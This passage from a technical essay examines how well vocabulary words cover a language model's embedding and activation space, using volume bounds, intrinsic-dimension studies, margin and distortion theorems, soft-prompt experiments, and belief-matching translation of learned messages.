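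Bau and colleagues also measured a baseline by applying a random rotation to the 256 units of one layer, which preserves all the information but replaces each unit with a mixture of units. With the same cut-off, the number of distinct concepts fell by 80 percent. Arbitrary directions in that layer would therefore yield roughly 20 percent of the original count, so a lenient threshold does not explain most of it.

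## How much of the space a vocabulary covers

Coverage is the share of vectors in a collection that lie within a chosen threshold of at least one entry in the reference set. Readers need to know the threshold, the reference set and the collection to interpret a coverage figure, because changing any of them can change the figure completely.

Suppose a model works in two dimensions and has six words, whose vectors are spaced 60 degrees apart. If a match must be within 15 degrees, each word covers an arc of 30 degrees, and the six words together cover half of all directions. With a threshold of 30 degrees, they cover every direction. If the reference set includes only every other word, coverage at 15 degrees falls to a quarter. Coverage also depends on which activations are collected. At 15 degrees, the six words would cover all of them if real text only produced activations within 10 degrees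 of some word, but none if it only produced activations within 10 degrees of the midpoints between words.

The 32 and 24 percent that Krojer and colleagues found for image patches are coverage figures in a sense, though they are based on GPT-5's judgment instead of a distance. Both figures used the same collection and judge, so the difference between them came from the reference set.

When people ask how much of embedding space words cover, they may mean every possible vector or only the activations that real text produces. Words could cover almost none of the possible vectors and still cover most of what a model computes.

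### The volume bound

Take the collection of all possible vectors first, and limit it for simplicity to a ball of radius 1 in $k$ dimensions. Each of $N$ words covers the points within a distance $r$ of it. Volume in $k$ dimensions grows with the $k$-th power of the radius, so one word covers at most $r^k$ of the ball, and

$$\text{coverage} \le N r^k.$$

Overlaps between the words' balls can only lower the figure, and so can parts that stick out of the space. For 50,000 words, the highest possible coverage is:

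| Dimensions $k$ | $r = 0.5$ | $r = 0.6$ | $r = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | no limit | no limit | no limit |
| 20 | 4.8% | no limit | no limit |
| 40 | 0.000005% | 0.007% | no limit |
| 4,096 | about $10^{-1228}$ | about $10^{-904}$ | about $10^{-183}$ |

"No limit" means that $N r^k$ is above 1, so the bound doesn't exclude full coverage. For $k = 20$ and $r = 0.6$, $N r^k$ is 1.8. The words may still not cover the space, since they could all be in one small part of it.

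For 50,000 words to fill 4,096 dimensions, $r$ would have to be at least 0.997, which is almost the radius of the whole ball. A larger vocabulary helps very little. At $r = 0.5$, 50,000 words are too few to fill the ball once $k$ exceeds 15.6, and doubling the number of words raises that limit by one dimension.

An $r$ of 0.5 is strict, since two vectors of length 1 that are 0.5 apart have a cosine of 0.875. In 20 dimensions, with a cosine threshold of 0.4, each word would cover about 4 percent of all directions, so the bound doesn't limit how much 50,000 words could cover together. With a threshold of 0.9, those words could cover at most 0.07 percent of the directions in 20 dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions, they could cover at most a fraction $10^{-152}$ of all directions, even with a threshold of 0.4.

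Words cover practically none of the full embedding space at any threshold people would use. But a model's activations occupy only part of that space, and how much of that part words cover depends mostly on how many dimensions the activations vary in.

### How many dimensions activations vary in

The intrinsic dimension of a set of vectors is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point in the set. A crumpled sheet of paper occupies three-dimensional space, but its intrinsic dimension is two because two numbers are enough to locate any point on it. If activations lie near such a surface, the surface's intrinsic dimension replaces 4,096 in the volume bound, at least when the surface bends only gently over distances of about $r$.

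A common estimator, TwoNN, uses only the distances from each vector to its two nearest neighbours. On a $k$-dimensional surface with evenly scattered points, the number of points within a distance $\rho$ grows as $\rho^k$. In high dimensions the second neighbour therefore tends to be hardly farther away than the first. If $\mu_i$ is the second distance divided by the first for vector $i$, then the average of $\ln \mu_i$ is $1/k$, which gives the estimate

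$$\hat{k} = \frac{n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln \mu_i}.$$

An average logarithm of 0.05, which means the second neighbour is about 5 percent farther away than the first, gives an estimate of 20, while an average of 0.5 gives 2. Two related methods, MLE and GRIDE, compare distances to neighbours farther away.

*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Mabrok, 2026) applied TwoNN to six models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The estimated intrinsic dimension rose through the early layers, peaked in the middle and fell towards the last layer. The peaks were all between 19 and 22, although the width of the activations ranged from 768 to 2,048. The MLE estimates peaked at 23 to 30 and were 11 to 17 in the last layer.

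Studies of larger models have found the same shape. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, observed the high-dimensional middle phase in five models. Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025), in *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, found a similar hump in 28 open models answering multiple-choice questions, most clearly in the MLP outputs. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) reports estimates that are always orders of magnitude below the models' widths, which all exceed 3,500. According to *Shaping Latent Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), the rise and fall is similar in models with 3.4 billion and 8 billion parameters. There seem to be no published estimates for the leading closed models, because outsiders can't read their activations.

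With $r = 0.5$, the volume bound implies that 50,000 words can cover at most 1.2 percent of the space in 22 dimensions, but it sets no limit in 15. If these estimates are accurate, words can't cover the middle layers at that threshold but might cover the last one.

Other measures give much larger numbers. Principal component analysis finds the perpendicular directions along which a set of vectors varies most, and one can then count how many are needed to reproduce the vectors. In *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026), 30 such directions accounted for 40 to 90 percent of the variation in activations with about 5,000 dimensions.

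Kim (2026), in *Measuring Layer-wise Intrinsic Dimensionality of FFNs in LLMs via PCA*, studied vectors inside the feed-forward layers of 58 models with up to 72 billion parameters, and counted the directions needed to reconstruct them with an average cosine of 0.99. In Qwen3-8B, the standard deviation of this count between layers was 19 percent of the layer's width, or more than 2,000 directions, so the counts must often be in the thousands.

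Dimension counts in the thousands and estimates of about 20 don't contradict each other. A method that compares neighbouring points measures a circle as one-dimensional, but reproducing the circle takes two perpendicular directions, and a curve that winds through the whole space could take all 4,096. Kim's threshold is also strict enough to include many small variations, and the vectors inside a feed-forward layer have more dimensions than the activations that pass between layers. If the neighbour-based estimate is right, it belongs in the volume bound.

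### How far to trust the estimates

The neighbour-based estimates are probably too low. In *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, Schulte and Rügamer (2026) drew 5,000 points at a time from balls of known dimension and ran TwoNN and MLE on them. Both methods underestimated the dimension, and the error grew quickly as the true dimension rose. Mabrok had only about 1,800 vectors per layer. With an estimated dimension of 20, there is no upper limit on coverage at $r = 0.6$, but if the true dimension were 40, coverage could be at most 0.007 percent.

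Schulte and Rügamer also argue that the estimates don't even track how the true dimension changes from layer to layer. For inputs of limited size, each layer of a model can stretch distances by no more than some fixed factor. Such a function can't raise dimension, for example by turning a line into a sheet, so the true dimension can never rise with depth. Yet the estimates rise in the early layers. For language models, the true dimension is zero at every layer, because there are only countably many finite texts, so each layer has only countably many activations, and a countable set has dimension zero.

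This is a serious problem for measuring dimension in the strict mathematical sense, which concerns infinitely small distances. It is less serious for coverage, which concerns distances near the threshold. A narrow ribbon looks like a line from far away, but a layer that stretches it sideways can make its second dimension visible at that scale. The dimension at a given scale can therefore rise even though the strict dimension can't. However, the estimators work at the scale of the nearest neighbours, which may not be close to the threshold.

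Schulte and Rügamer suggest reading the estimates as a sign of how evenly variation is spread across directions. An entropy measure of that spread followed a curve very similar to that of the estimates across the layers of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B.

The estimated dimension also depends on the choice of texts. Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026), in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, took 10,000 texts that each ended in a noun and varied the number of different nouns from 1 to 10,000. They used GRIDE, an estimator with an adjustable number of neighbours. If there are more texts per noun than neighbours, the neighbours are mostly other uses of the same noun, and the estimate reflects how one word varies with its context. With fewer texts per noun, it reflects how different words relate to each other. In all eight models they tested,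 which had from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, the switch came at the point expected from these counts.

The number of different words in a sample can reverse a result. When Osman and colleagues used 25 nouns and 25 prepositions, with 400 texts per word, prepositions varied in more dimensions than nouns in Qwen3-8B. Nouns had at first seemed to vary in more dimensions, but that sample had more than 2,600 different nouns and only about 43 prepositions.

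Mabrok's sample includes every position in ordinary passages. The nearest neighbours of an activation over "the" are probably other uses of "the", while a rare word's neighbours must be different words. The estimate of about 20 therefore probably mixes variation among uses of the same word with variation between words. The estimates for the six models may also agree so closely partly because they use the same estimator and sample size.

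It seems safe to conclude that activations vary in far fewer ways than their width would allow. But their dimension $k$ is too uncertain for the volume bound to show whether words cover the activations. One can measure coverage directly, without estimating $k$, by collecting activations from real text, finding the best match for each and counting how many pass the threshold.

### Token embeddings do not form a smooth surface

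The reference set has its own shape, separate from that of the activations. In *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) tested whether the token embeddings of GPT-2, Llemma-7B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B lie on a manifold, which is a smooth surface with the same dimension everywhere.

For each token, they counted how many other tokens lie within a distance $\rho$ and plotted the logarithm of the count against the logarithm of $\rho$. On a smooth surface the count grows as $\rho^k$, so the plot is a straight line whose slope $k$ is the dimension. A significant change of slope is evidence against a manifold. They also tested a looser hypothesis, which allows the slope to fall but not rise as $\rho$ grows. A rope fits this hypothesis because it is three-dimensional up close and one-dimensional from a distance.

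Some tokens failed the first test in all four models: 68 of 50,257 in GPT-2, 33 of 32,016 in Llemma, 40 in Mistral and 54 in Pythia. Every model except Pythia also had tokens that failed the looser test. Few tokens failed, but a manifold has to be smooth everywhere, and the tokens that passed may have had too few neighbours to show an irregularity.

The tests depend on an assumption about curvature. A smooth curve can pass through any finite set of points if it bends sharply enough, so the result excludes only surfaces that bend gently. Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that they had to estimate how much bending to allow by inspecting plots for a random sample of tokens.

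The local dimensions are more informative about coverage than the number of failures. Close to a token, GPT-2's median dimension was 389, with the middle half of tokens between 20 and 531. Farther out, the median was 14. Mistral's median fell from 48 to 6. Llemma uses the same token list as Mistral, but its median fell from 4,096, the full width of the space, to 11. The shape must therefore depend heavily on training, and there is no single $k$ for the reference set. The same distance threshold could include many words around one token and none around another.

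Many of the irregular tokens are word fragments or can only begin a word. Some, such as "affect" and "monitor", have several meanings or grammatical roles. Robinson and colleagues suspect that multiple meanings cause some of the irregularities, which is plausible, but they did not check how common such words are among regular tokens.

The finding concerns the token embeddings alone. Mabrok accepts it and proposes that a smooth surface appears only after the first layer. The evidence is that estimates of dimension behave normally from layer 1 onwards and estimates of curvature are low. Osman and colleagues' data are a reason for caution, because the activations for one word formed their own cluster in the early and middle layers, and a set of clusters needn't be a single surface.

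### Regions, margins and the expressibility gap

Mabrok uses this picture to ask how much of what a model represents its vocabulary does not cover. Each token $t$ has a region containing all activations for which $t$ has the highest score in the last layer. If all token vectors have the same length and no constants are added to the scores, the highest-scoring token is also the one whose vector is nearest to the activation. Together, the regions cover the whole surface.

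Some activations are deep inside a region and others are close to a border. Mabrok measures this with the margin, the difference between the highest and the second-highest score:

$$m(h) = s_{\text{first}}(h) - s_{\text{second}}(h).$$

Probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the scores, so with a margin of $m$, the top token is $e^{m}$ times as likely as the second. With a margin of 0.5, it is 1.65 times as likely. The expressibility gap for a threshold $\varepsilon$ is the part of the surface where the margin is below $\varepsilon$, and $\eta(\varepsilon)$ is the gap's share of the surface. Mabrok interprets the gap as the set of states that the vocabulary can't express with confidence.

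The first theorem is that $\eta(\varepsilon)$ grows in proportion to $\varepsilon$ when $\varepsilon$ is small. Activations with small margins form a thin strip along the borders between regions, and doubling $\varepsilon$ roughly doubles the width of the strip. The share is larger if the borders are long, and smaller if the margin rises steeply on either side of them. (The proof treats the lowest steepness as if it applied everywhere, so the constant in the theorem is not exact, but this doesn't affect the proportionality.)

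To test the prediction, Mabrok computed margins for passages from Wikipedia and fitted $\eta(\varepsilon) \propto \varepsilon^{\beta}$. The theorem predicts a $\beta$ of 1.

| Model | Peak dimension (TwoNN) | Median margin | Margin below 0.5 | $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124M) | 19.2 | 0.49 | 51% | 1.12 |
| OPT-125M | 19.5 | 0.54 | 47% | 0.93 |
| Pythia-160M | 21.7 | 0.51 | 49% | 1.03 |
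| Pythia-1B | 22.1 | 0.56 | 45% | 1.02 |
| OPT-1.3B | 20.9 | 0.64 | 40% | 0.87 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 20.2 | 0.59 | 43% | 0.95 |

All six values of $\beta$ are close to 1. Mabrok concludes from the shares below 0.5 that a substantial part of the surface is in the ambiguous zone between tokens.

### What a small margin shows

After "Would you like a cup of", a model might give "tea" and "coffee" almost equal scores. The margin would be close to zero although no word is missing, because both words fit and the context doesn't determine which comes next. The lowest 5 percent of margins were below about 0.05 in all six models, which Mabrok attributes to places like this one, where several continuations are valid whatever the size of the model.

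A large margin doesn't show that a word fits, either. For example, with two words, A = (1, 0) and B = (0.6, 0.8), the activation (0.9, 0.45) scores 0.9 with both, so its margin is zero, but it is only 0.46 away from each. The activation (5, −5) scores 5 with A and −1 with B, so its margin is 6, but it is 6.4 away from A, its nearest word. Coverage depends on the distance to the nearest word, while the margin compares the scores of two words, so the expressibility gap is not the complement of coverage.

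The test of the theorem is also much easier to pass than it looks. If a quantity can be arbitrarily close to zero and has positive probability density there, the chance of finding it below a small $\varepsilon$ is proportional to $\varepsilon$. This holds whether or not the quantity involves surfaces or vocabularies, so independent random scores would produce the same straight line.

A normal distribution centred on zero, with the signs ignored, closely reproduces GPT-2's reported margins, even though its formula includes no geometry. With its standard deviation set to 0.72 to match GPT-2's median margin, its 5th, 25th, 75th and 95th percentiles are 0.05, 0.23, 0.83 and 1.42, compared with 0.04, 0.23, 0.86 and 1.48 for GPT-2. In both cases, 51 percent of the values are below 0.5.

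The theorem is about the volume of a surface, while the test counts positions in a text. The two agree only if text produces activations evenly across the surface, which is very unlikely because some words and constructions are much more common than others. So 51 percent is the share of predictions that were close calls, and the share of the space near a border could be very different.

The margins are surprisingly small. The 95th percentiles were between 1.5 and 1.8, so in 95 percent of positions the top token was at most four to six times as likely as the second. Yet even small models are often nearly certain of the next token, for example when it completes a familiar name. The measurement would be worth repeating, preferably on current models, since GPT-2, OPT and Pythia date from 2019 to 2023 and margins grew with size even within this group.

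### The distortion bound

Mabrok's second theorem is closer to the question of coverage, because it concerns the distance between activations and words. Define the distortion $D$ as the average squared distance from an activation to its nearest word, measured along the surface. If the surface has $k$ dimensions and volume $V$, the theorem states that

$$D \ge c_k \, \nu_{\min} \left(\frac{V}{N}\right)^{2/k},$$

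where $\nu_{\min}$ is the lowest density of activations anywhere on the surface and $c_k$ depends only on $k$.

The reasoning is similar to that for the volume bound. The $N$ regions have an average volume of $V/N$. For a region of a given volume, the average squared distance from its points to its word is lowest when the region is a ball centred on the word. The radius of a ball grows as the $k$-th root of its volume, so the squared distance grows as the volume to the power $2/k$. The overall average is lowest when all the regions have equal volume, and summing over the regions in that case gives the bound.

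The distortion bound therefore falls only as $N^{-2/k}$ when the vocabulary grows. With 20 dimensions, doubling the vocabulary lowers the bound by 7 percent, and halving the bound requires 1,024 times as many words, or about 51 million instead of 50,000. With 50 dimensions, halving the bound requires 33 million times as many words.

The last step of the proof contains a mistake. The derivation ends with an extra factor of $V$ on the right-hand side, which Mabrok "absorbs" into the constant. But $V$ isn't a constant, and without it the theorem can be false. Consider a circle with a circumference of 0.1, activations spread evenly around it, and $N$ words at equal intervals. Each word's region is an arc of length $0.1/N$, so the average squared distance from an activation to the nearest word is $0.01/(12N^2)$. The theorem as stated requires at least $0.1/(12N^2)$, which is ten times as much.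 Restoring the factor of $V$ makes the bound exact in this case. It doesn't change the exponent, so the conclusion about vocabulary size still holds.

It is less clear how much the corrected bound implies for real models. Its proof uses a formula for the volume of a ball that is accurate on a curved surface only if the ball is small. With 50,000 words in 20 dimensions, each region's radius would be about 58 percent of the whole space's, which isn't small. The bound also shrinks with $\nu_{\min}$, so if text almost never produces activations in some part of the surface, the bound is close to zero and excludes nothing. It also assumes that the word vectors lie on the same surface as the activations, which nobody has shown. If they lie off it, they would be farther from the activations, and the vocabulary's coverage would be worse than the theorem implies. Mabrok's experiments did not measure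 the distortion.

Even a correct and tight version of the volume bound would limit only single-token labels. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives 2.5 billion two-token sequences. If each sequence had its own point in a 20-dimensional space, the bound would no longer rule out full coverage at $r = 0.5$. Sentences allow far more combinations.

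## Vectors that influence a model but correspond to no word

Most of the embedding space is far from any word, but a language model will process any input vector, even one that is not a token's embedding. Researchers can therefore choose a vector, look up its nearest word, and check whether the model treats the vector as that word. Some have chosen vectors at random, and others have trained them to produce a particular effect.

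### Asking a model to define a point

Watkins (2023), in *Mapping the semantic void*, explored the input space of GPT-J, an open model with 50,257 tokens and embeddings of 4,096 numbers. Nearly all the token embeddings have a length of about 2 and lie about 1 from their average, the centroid, which is 1.72 from the origin. Watkins first pictured them as filling a ring where two hollow spheres intersect. Commenters replied that a single bell-shaped cloud centred away from the origin would produce the same measurements, because distances vary little in thousands of dimensions.

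The measurements fit that correction. If a token's offset from the centroid has length 1 and is at a right angle to the centroid vector, which has length 1.72, the token's embedding should have length $\sqrt{1.72^2 + 1^2} = 1.99$. The same numbers imply an average cosine of about 0.75 between two random tokens, so a cosine search among these embeddings needs the centroid subtracted first.

To test a point that isn't a token, Watkins inserted its vector into the embedding table and had GPT-J continue a sentence beginning "A typical definition of", followed by the new entry in quotation marks. This was repeated for 100 random vectors at each of 112 distances from the centroid:

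| Distance from centroid | What GPT-J's definitions were about |
|---|---|
| 0 | "a person who is not a member of a group" |
| 0.5 | People who belong to groups |
| 1 | Mostly the same, with some about authority, states of being and abilities |
| 5 to 10 | The widest variety, including royalty, animals, holes and small round objects |
| Above 500 | Mostly people in a group with some common characteristic |

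The real tokens are at a distance of about 1, but random vectors at that distance did not get similar definitions. Watkins later sampled 1,000 points at distances between 0.9 and 1.1, and 94 percent of their definitions fell under four themes: group membership (63 percent), being able to do something, making something, and states of being. Ordinary nouns such as "broccoli" or "transistor" almost never appeared.

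Starting from a real token gives very different results. In *Mapping the semantic void II* (2024), Watkins moved ten token embeddings directly towards and away from the centroid. GPT-J defined "broccoli" as a vegetable or plant at every tested distance from the centroid between about 0.53 and 145. Just below 0.53, the definition became "a person who is a member of the British Royal Family". Beyond 145, it was about members of a group with common beliefs.

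Watkins also moved in ten steps from one token's embedding to another's. Between "radio" and "laundry", GPT-J's definitions were about broadcasting up to the halfway point. It defined the next point as a place where people buy and sell things, and the one after that as a place where clothes are washed. The nearest token also changes halfway, so one could have predicted most of these definitions from it. Only a few definitions combined both words, such as one between "Laos" and "trumpet" that described a trumpet-like instrument in the traditional music of Laos and Cambodia.

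The nearest word was a worse guide to GPT-J's definitions when Watkins moved tokens in random directions while keeping their distance from the centroid fixed. Once a vector was more than 1 away from its token, GPT-J's definition of it kept almost no trace of the original. But two points that are 1 apart on a sphere of radius 1 still have a cosine of 0.5, measured from the sphere's centre, which is far above the roughly 0.07 expected for a random vector's best match in an even space. The original token would therefore still be the nearest word by a wide margin, even though GPT-J no longer defined the vector as that word.

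### Normalisation or a default answer?

Several commenters suspected that normalisation caused the stock definitions. On the line through "broccoli", the definition changes completely between distances of 100 and 1,000. At first sight, normalisation should prevent this, because the vector's direction from the origin changes by less than one degree over that range, so the first layer receives practically the same input.

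A commenter on *Mapping the semantic void II* proposed an explanation:

1. An early attention head adds a component to the inserted vector that marks it as the word to be defined. The size of this component is limited.
2. If the inserted vector is very long, the next normalisation shrinks the mark to almost nothing, along with everything else.
3. A later head, which should collect information from the marked position, doesn't find it, and the model produces a generic definition.

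The commenter hadn't checked any of these steps, and Watkins replied with an observation that seemed to count against them. When the prompt contained nothing between the quotation marks, GPT-J's most likely definition was "A person who is a member of a group." Someone with access to the base version of GPT-4 reported the same result. These prompts contained only ordinary tokens, so the stock definition doesn't require extreme vectors.

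The two explanations are compatible, though. Normalisation could explain why information from a distant vector is lost, while the empty string shows what GPT-J produces when it is given no information. Near the centroid, a vector contains little more than the component that all tokens share, which doesn't identify any of them. The commenter had similarly argued that in both cases the model is in effect defining a token that isn't there. On this reading, the stock definitions are a default answer and carry no information about the region of space that the vector came from.

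Watkins then tested fifteen more base models from the GPT-2, Pythia, OpenLLaMA, Mistral and StableLM families. Nearly all of them commonly produced definitions about group membership. Eight of the sixteen models, counting GPT-J, produced the same definition, word for word, about someone who doesn't belong to the Mormon church. Two Pythia models also gave that definition for the empty string. But in the GPT-2 models and the largest Pythia models, very distant vectors produced nonsense.

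The default reading explains the vague definitions better than the oddly specific ones. The specific ones may arise partly because some of these outputs were generated by always choosing the most probable next token, and only a few continuations are likely after a phrase such as "a member of the Church of". Watkins concluded from the empty-string results that normalisation does not play a central role, but those results show only that the stock definitions can occur without extreme vectors.

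Like a nearest-word search, a definition prompt returns an answer for any vector. The empty string is a useful baseline, because if the model gives the same definition for it, that definition is not evidence about the vector.

### Soft prompts

Random vectors mostly have dull effects. A soft prompt is a short sequence of input vectors that researchers train to have a useful one. They place the vectors before the embeddings of the ordinary text and adjust them to make the right answers more likely, while the model itself stays fixed. If $P$ is the soft prompt, $x$ a text, $y$ the right answer and $\theta$ the model's parameters, training looks for

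$$P^* = \arg\max_P \sum_{(x,y)} \log p_\theta(y \mid [P; x]).$$

Only $P$ changes. Nothing in the formula keeps the vectors in $P$ near any word, although researchers often start from the embeddings of real words. A similar procedure can train a vector to serve as a new word.

In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) trained soft prompts for Google's T5 models. For the largest model, which has 11 billion parameters, soft prompts did as well on a set of language-understanding tasks as training the entire model. A prompt of five vectors has only 20,480 numbers.

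They also looked up the five tokens nearest to each trained vector by cosine similarity. These often formed tight groups, such as "entirely", "completely", "totally", "altogether" and "100%", which random vectors did not produce. The names of the answer categories often appeared among the neighbours. Prompts trained on a set of yes-or-no questions, about a fifth of which concerned nature or science, had many neighbours such as "science" and "technology". But the nearest words made little sense when read in sequence.

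Lester and colleagues took the groups as a sign that the vectors were "word-like". That reasonably describes the vectors' positions, but a vector that starts at "technology" and stays nearby will have "technologies" as a neighbour whatever effect it has on the model. The category names are better evidence because they also appeared as neighbours when training started from random numbers.

### Prompts that spell out a different task

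Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, tested whether the nearest words have to reflect the effect at all. They trained soft prompts to do one task while staying close to a text about something else. Their objective was

$$\ell'(P) = \ell(P) + \gamma \, \frac{\|P - E(t)\|^2}{L},$$

where $\ell(P)$ is the error on the task, $E(t)$ contains the token embeddings of the chosen text $t$, and $L$ is the number of tokens. A larger $\gamma$ keeps the prompt closer to the text. They mostly used 0.01.

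The researchers tested GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters, on five classification tasks. For each task they used the same 62 texts, made up of 32 instructions for other tasks and 30 random sentences from a large collection. They started training the vectors from the text's own embeddings. After training, they replaced each vector with its nearest token by inner product and measured how many words matched the chosen text, using the F1 score, which is 100 percent for a perfect match.

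| Task | Accuracy without the constraint | Accuracy with it | Match with the unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 2 classes | 92.4% | 91.9% | 98.1% |
| Film reviews, 5 classes | 50.3% | 49.3% | 94.2% |
| News topics | 88.1% | 87.3% | 97.4% |
| Subjective or objective | 90.5% | 89.2% | 95.9% |
| Type of question | 88.0% | 86.0% | 86.1% |

One prompt sorted news articles by topic with 89.2 percent accuracy, even though the words nearest to its vectors formed an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. Another prompt, whose nearest words formed a line of computer code, rated film reviews about as well as an unconstrained prompt.

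Keeping a prompt's vectors near a text that correctly described the task lowered accuracy by 1.6 percent on average, about the same as keeping them near an unrelated text. On the two-class film reviews, the loss fell from 1.2 percent in the smallest GPT-2 to 0.2 percent in the largest. Very short prompts were an exception, as the match with the text was below 60 percent when the prompt had only four vectors.

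Khashabi and colleagues also proved that each word is the nearest one to infinitely many vectors. Suppose the closest other word to "river" is at a distance $d$. By the triangle inequality, any vector less than $d/2$ from "river" is closer to it than to every other word, and there are infinitely many such vectors. This holds for true distances but not always for the inner product they used in the experiment, where a short word vector may never have the highest score. The experiment, not the proof, shows that vectors around a word can have different effects.

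These prompts were designed to mislead, and GPT-2 dates from 2019. The result shows that a vector's position in embedding space can fail to match its effect on the model, but not how often this happens when nobody is trying to cause it.

### Newer tests

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts*, provide evidence from ordinary training. They used soft prompts of 256 vectors to give a model the skills of a "teacher", a version of the same model with additional reinforcement learning. The prompts recovered at least 90 percent of the teacher's improvement in 22 of 23 settings, which covered mathematics, programming and agent tasks.

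In the six models checked, 84 to 100 percent of the trained vectors still had their starting token as the nearest word. In five of the models, however, the vectors had moved far from that token, with a median cosine of 0.25 to 0.34. High-dimensional geometry probably explains how both can be true. If training adds a component at a right angle to the starting vector, a cosine of 0.3 means the addition is about three times as long as the starting vector. The addition is likely to be nearly perpendicular to most other words too, so none of them is closer than the starting token.

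A threshold based on random vectors could well accept these matches. The vectors really are close to the matched words, but that closeness reflects where training began, so replacing every vector with its nearest word would mostly restore the untrained prompt.

For one mathematics prompt, Zhang and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to compare next-token probabilities in the prompted model and its teacher. The soft prompt closed 86.8 percent of the original gap. It made tokens such as "But", "Check" and the question mark more likely and "So" and "Thus" less likely, which suggests that it makes the model check its intermediate results. Written instructions to check the work closed at most 2.1 percent of the gap. The researchers conclude that the prompt contains no message that can be put into words, but the evidence doesn't establish this, because some other text might work better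 than the ones they tried.

Nearest words can also work well. A direct test of a nearest-word label is to replace each trained vector with its nearest word and see whether the effect remains. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) tried this on a model that reads both images and text, and most of the improvement remained, whether the replacement was the nearest text token or the nearest image patch. When the researchers removed an object's name from the query, so that the trained vectors had to stand in for it, the nearest image patches showed that object, but they didn't when the name stayed in the query.

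Other researchers have tried to make soft prompts readable. Patel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts*, trained prompts for GPT-2 to be both interpretable and effective, and found a trade-off between the two. Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026), in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B to turn a finished soft prompt into a written instruction. They tested each instruction by using it as the prompt and measuring how much the output overlapped with the correct answers. On new tasks, the instructions scored 0.22, or 32 percent of the soft prompts' score of about 0.7. An earlier method reached 13 percent.

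That 32 percent probably understates how good the translations were. On the training tasks, the original human-written instructions scored only about 0.2, so even a correct description of a task may be much less effective than a soft prompt. But some translations were wrong. For example, a prompt for rating film reviews was translated as an instruction to sort messages into invitations and requests for retweets.

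### What follows about nearest words

The argument against relying on the nearest word has four steps:

1. Nearest-word matching uses only a vector's position, so all vectors with the same nearest word get the same label.
2. Vectors with the same nearest words can have different effects.
3. The label therefore doesn't determine the effect.
4. If a vector's meaning includes what it does in the model, the label doesn't determine its meaning either.

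The first step is true by definition. Khashabi and colleagues support the second step, since they trained prompts for five different tasks towards the same texts. The third follows from the first two. The fourth depends on what "meaning" covers, and someone who only wants to know what a vector resembles can reject it.

A strict enough distance threshold would limit the errors from matching vectors to words. A model's output changes continuously with its input, so a vector extremely close to "river" must have nearly the same effect as "river". The soft-prompt results show that a vector's nearest word can still be too far away for their effects to be similar. Nobody seems to have measured how close a vector must be, and the distance probably differs between words and models.

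It is also unclear how far the argument applies to activations. Soft prompts come from a search for vectors with a certain effect, and the search can use parts of the space that ordinary text never reaches. The nearest word may be a better guide to activations that a model computes from ordinary text, as it was for the points between "radio" and "laundry". It can still be evidence about such an activation, but the strength of that evidence has to be measured, for example with the replacement test.

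### Matching by effect

The alternative is to choose the word with the most similar effect. *Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017) develops a version of this for pairs of artificial agents that learn to send each other vectors as messages in cooperative games. In one game, two cars have to cross an intersection without seeing each other. The vectors don't come from a human vocabulary, and there are no translated examples to learn from.

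Their criterion is that two messages mean the same if they lead a listener to the same beliefs about the speaker's situation. Let $x_a$ be what the speaker observes and $x_b$ what the listener observes. After message $z$, the listener's belief is

$$\beta(z, x_b) = p(x_a \mid z, x_b),$$

which follows by Bayes' rule from how often speakers send $z$ in each situation. The mismatch between an agent's message $z$ and a human message $z'$ is

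$$q(z, z') = \mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\beta(z, x_b) \,\|\, \beta(z', x_b)\big)\right],$$

averaged over situations in which the messages are likely to occur. The translation of $z$ is the human message with the lowest $q$.

"Effect" could also mean what the listener does, which can lead to a different translation. In an example from Andreas and colleagues, one language has a name for each of three shapes, and the other has only "few" and "many", for the number of sides. The listener must pull a lever for "large" or "small". The hexagon and the shape with few sides are large, and the other many-sided shape is small.

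If "hexagon" becomes "many", the listener gives the hexagon a probability of one half, which is a mismatch of 1 bit, and may pull the wrong lever. If it becomes "few", the listener will pull the right lever but believes something false about the shape, and the mismatch is infinite. The researchers matched beliefs because they wanted people to understand the agents as well as cooperate with them.

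Matching beliefs still gives some protection against bad actions. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and the mismatch is at most $D$ (in nats, where 1 bit is 0.69), a listener who acts rationally on its beliefs loses at most $\sqrt{2D}$ in expected reward. If the mismatch is 0.02, the loss is at most 0.2. For the hexagon and "many", the bound is 1.18, which is uninformative because the loss can't exceed 1 anyway.

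In the driving game, a simulated human listener had to guess which of two situations an agent's translated message came from. The listener was right 57 percent of the time with belief matching and 45 percent with the human message most common in the same situations, while random guessing would give 50 percent. When human messages were translated for agents, belief matching reached 61 percent. These gains are small, and agents that shared a language reached 85 percent. Belief matching also did better than random guessing and choosing the most common message in two simpler games, identifying colours and pictures of birds.

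The method also needs much more information than a nearest-word search. Andreas and colleagues had to know which situations could occur and how likely each one was, and they needed a record of what people say in each one. For the driving game, they collected nearly 400 games with more than 2,000 human messages. Even with this information, they could only estimate $q$ by sampling.

For a language model, one could use the model's next-token probabilities in place of the listener's beliefs. The best word for a vector would be the one that changes these probabilities least when it replaces the vector. Testing 50,000 words in 1,000 texts would take 50 million runs of the model for a single vector, whereas a nearest-word search takes one matrix multiplication. The answer would also depend on the choice of texts, and there is no natural choice for a vector that never occurs in ordinary use.

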